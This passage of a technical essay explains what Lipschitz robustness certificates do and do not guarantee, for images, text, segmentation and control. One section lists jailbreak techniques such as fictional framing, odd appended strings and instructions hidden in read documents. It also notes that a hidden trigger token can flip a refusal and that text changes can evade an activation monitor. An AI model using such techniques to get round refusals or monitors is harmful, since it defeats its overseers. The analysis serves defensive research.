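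If a layer computes Wx from inputs x of length at most 1, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, whose size is ‖g‖‖x‖. If the later layers and the loss are all 1-Lipschitz, ‖g‖ is at most 1, so the gradient with respect to W also has size at most 1. This limit is known before training starts. But if the bound is a hundred times larger than the real gradients, the method adds a hundred times more noise than necessary.

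### Small changes in a chosen norm

For a classifier, the guarantee covers every change smaller than the certified radius, but no larger change, even a harmless one. Brightening a 32-by-32 colour image by 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale moves it a Euclidean distance of about 2.2, more than 15 times the standard radius of 36/255. The certificate does not apply to this change, although a person would hardly see a difference in content. Turning the image slightly or shifting it by a few pixels can produce even larger distances.

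A developer has to justify the choice of norm and radius for each application. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures should address where appropriate. It does not prescribe a norm, a radius or a Lipschitz bound. A developer could offer a certificate as evidence, but would still have to argue that the input changes it covers resemble those the system will encounter in use.

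A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a large radius guarantees that it makes the same mistake on similar images. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer when the model is used, and that no current method comes close to certifying it. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only in testing, where the images have known labels.

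### What the bound says about text

Text consists of separate tokens, so edits have a minimum size. If the two closest token vectors are a distance r apart, replacing a token changes the input by at least r. If the certified radius is smaller than r, no other text of the same length lies within it, so the certificate covers no edits.

To cover replacing one token with a neighbour at distance r, the gap has to exceed √2Lr. Replacing k tokens in this way changes the input by √k r in the Euclidean norm, so the gap has to exceed

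√2 L √k r.

If token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, r is √2. The required gap is then 2L for one replacement and about 8.9L for 20.

Training cannot always make the gap this large. If two texts should get different answers, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between them, because otherwise some point between them would be certified for both answers. When changing "now" to "not" reverses the right answer, a correct classifier cannot certify both texts against a one-token change. This limit holds for every classifier and every way of computing the radius, so a tighter bound does not help.

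*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) reports that three-layer text classifiers reached radii of 1.733 on Yelp reviews and 0.979 on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. The best earlier method reached 0.061 and 0.110. For a duplicate-question classifier built on BERT, the radius rose from 0.071 to 0.368. Whether a radius of 1.733 covers even one replaced word depends on how far apart the word vectors are. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences.

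Insertions are harder to cover than replacements because adding a word near the start of a text moves every later word to a new position. When two texts of about 1,000 tokens are compared position by position, and the tokens are perpendicular vectors of length 1, a single insertion can put the texts about 45 apart. The same insertion is tiny in the Wasserstein distance, but a fixed context constant then leaves each token with very little influence.

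Edit distance is a more natural measure for text. It counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a method that trains convolutional text classifiers to be 1-Lipschitz in this distance. LipsLev certifies a text against one or two edits with a single run of the network. In a presentation of the method, Abad Rocamora (2025) lists tokenisers, self-attention and larger models as open challenges. Tokenisers are a problem because changing one character can split a word into several different tokens.

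Edit distance does not measure meaning. Inserting two letters turns "safe" into "unsafe", so a classifier that labels both words correctly cannot be certified robust to two edits at either word. A faithful paraphrase, by contrast, may need a hundred edits.

Verification can handle other sets of edits directly. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, extended verification to decoder-only Transformers, the type used in most language models. Their method, ARC-Tran, accepts arbitrary sets of edits, whereas earlier methods for Transformers handled only edits that preserve length, such as word substitutions. Someone still has to specify which edits should leave the answer unchanged.

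### Jailbreaks and hidden triggers

Jailbreaks replace or insert far too many tokens to fall within any certified radius in the results above. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Attackers may rephrase the request, add a fictional setting, append a string of odd-looking characters, or hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

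A small Lipschitz constant would not prevent a hidden trigger word from controlling a network's answer. If changing one token moves the input by √2, a 1-Lipschitz classifier can change the difference between two scores by 2, for example from 1 in favour of refusing to 1 in favour of complying.

When a model generates text by always choosing the highest-scoring token, its whole reply is guaranteed to stay the same only within the smallest certified radius of any step. That radius can be tiny because replies often contain near-ties, such as a choice between two synonyms. With L = 1, a gap of 0.001 between the top two scores at one step reduces the radius for the entire reply to 0.0007. If the model chooses a different token, the input to the next step differs by a whole token. The change may be harmless, but the certificate gives no way to tell it from a harmful one.

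### Where the guarantee is more useful

An attacker who controls a language model's token vectors can make small continuous changes to them directly instead of choosing other words, and a certificate in embedding space covers such changes up to its radius. However, an attacker with this much access usually has no reason to keep the changes small. The certificate is more useful against errors whose maximum size is known, such as those from storing the vectors at lower precision.

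The guarantee suits images and sensor readings better than text, because their values can change by small amounts and engineers often know how large the noise can be. A model that reads both text and images could be certified against changes to the image while the text stays fixed. A bound in the query alone, like the one Furuya and colleagues prove for their Transformer, would cover this case only if the image entered entirely through the query. If the image entered as context, the much larger context constant would apply.

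Certificates can also limit the number of errors when they cannot rule out every error. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to each pixel, for example to mark a tumour in a scan. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) bounds the worst case by considering every score change of length up to Lε. If L = 1, ε = 1 and every pixel has a gap of 0.5, closing one gap requires a score change of squared length 0.125, and the squared lengths can add up to at most 1. An attacker can therefore change the class of at most eight pixels, however large the image is. The true maximum may be lower, because some of these score changes may not be possible to produce by changing the image.

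When a component is part of a larger system, its Lipschitz bound limits how much an error in its input can change its output. If a position sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres and the controller has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the sensor error changes the command by at most 0.2. This calculation requires no details of the other components, provided that the limit on the sensor error is correct.

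The same approach is harder to apply to a monitor that reads a language model's internal vectors and raises an alarm. If the monitor is 1-Lipschitz and its score is 3 above the alarm threshold, an attacker has to move the internal vector by at least 3 to prevent the alarm. But the attacker controls the text, and no useful bound limits how far a change in the text can move that vector.
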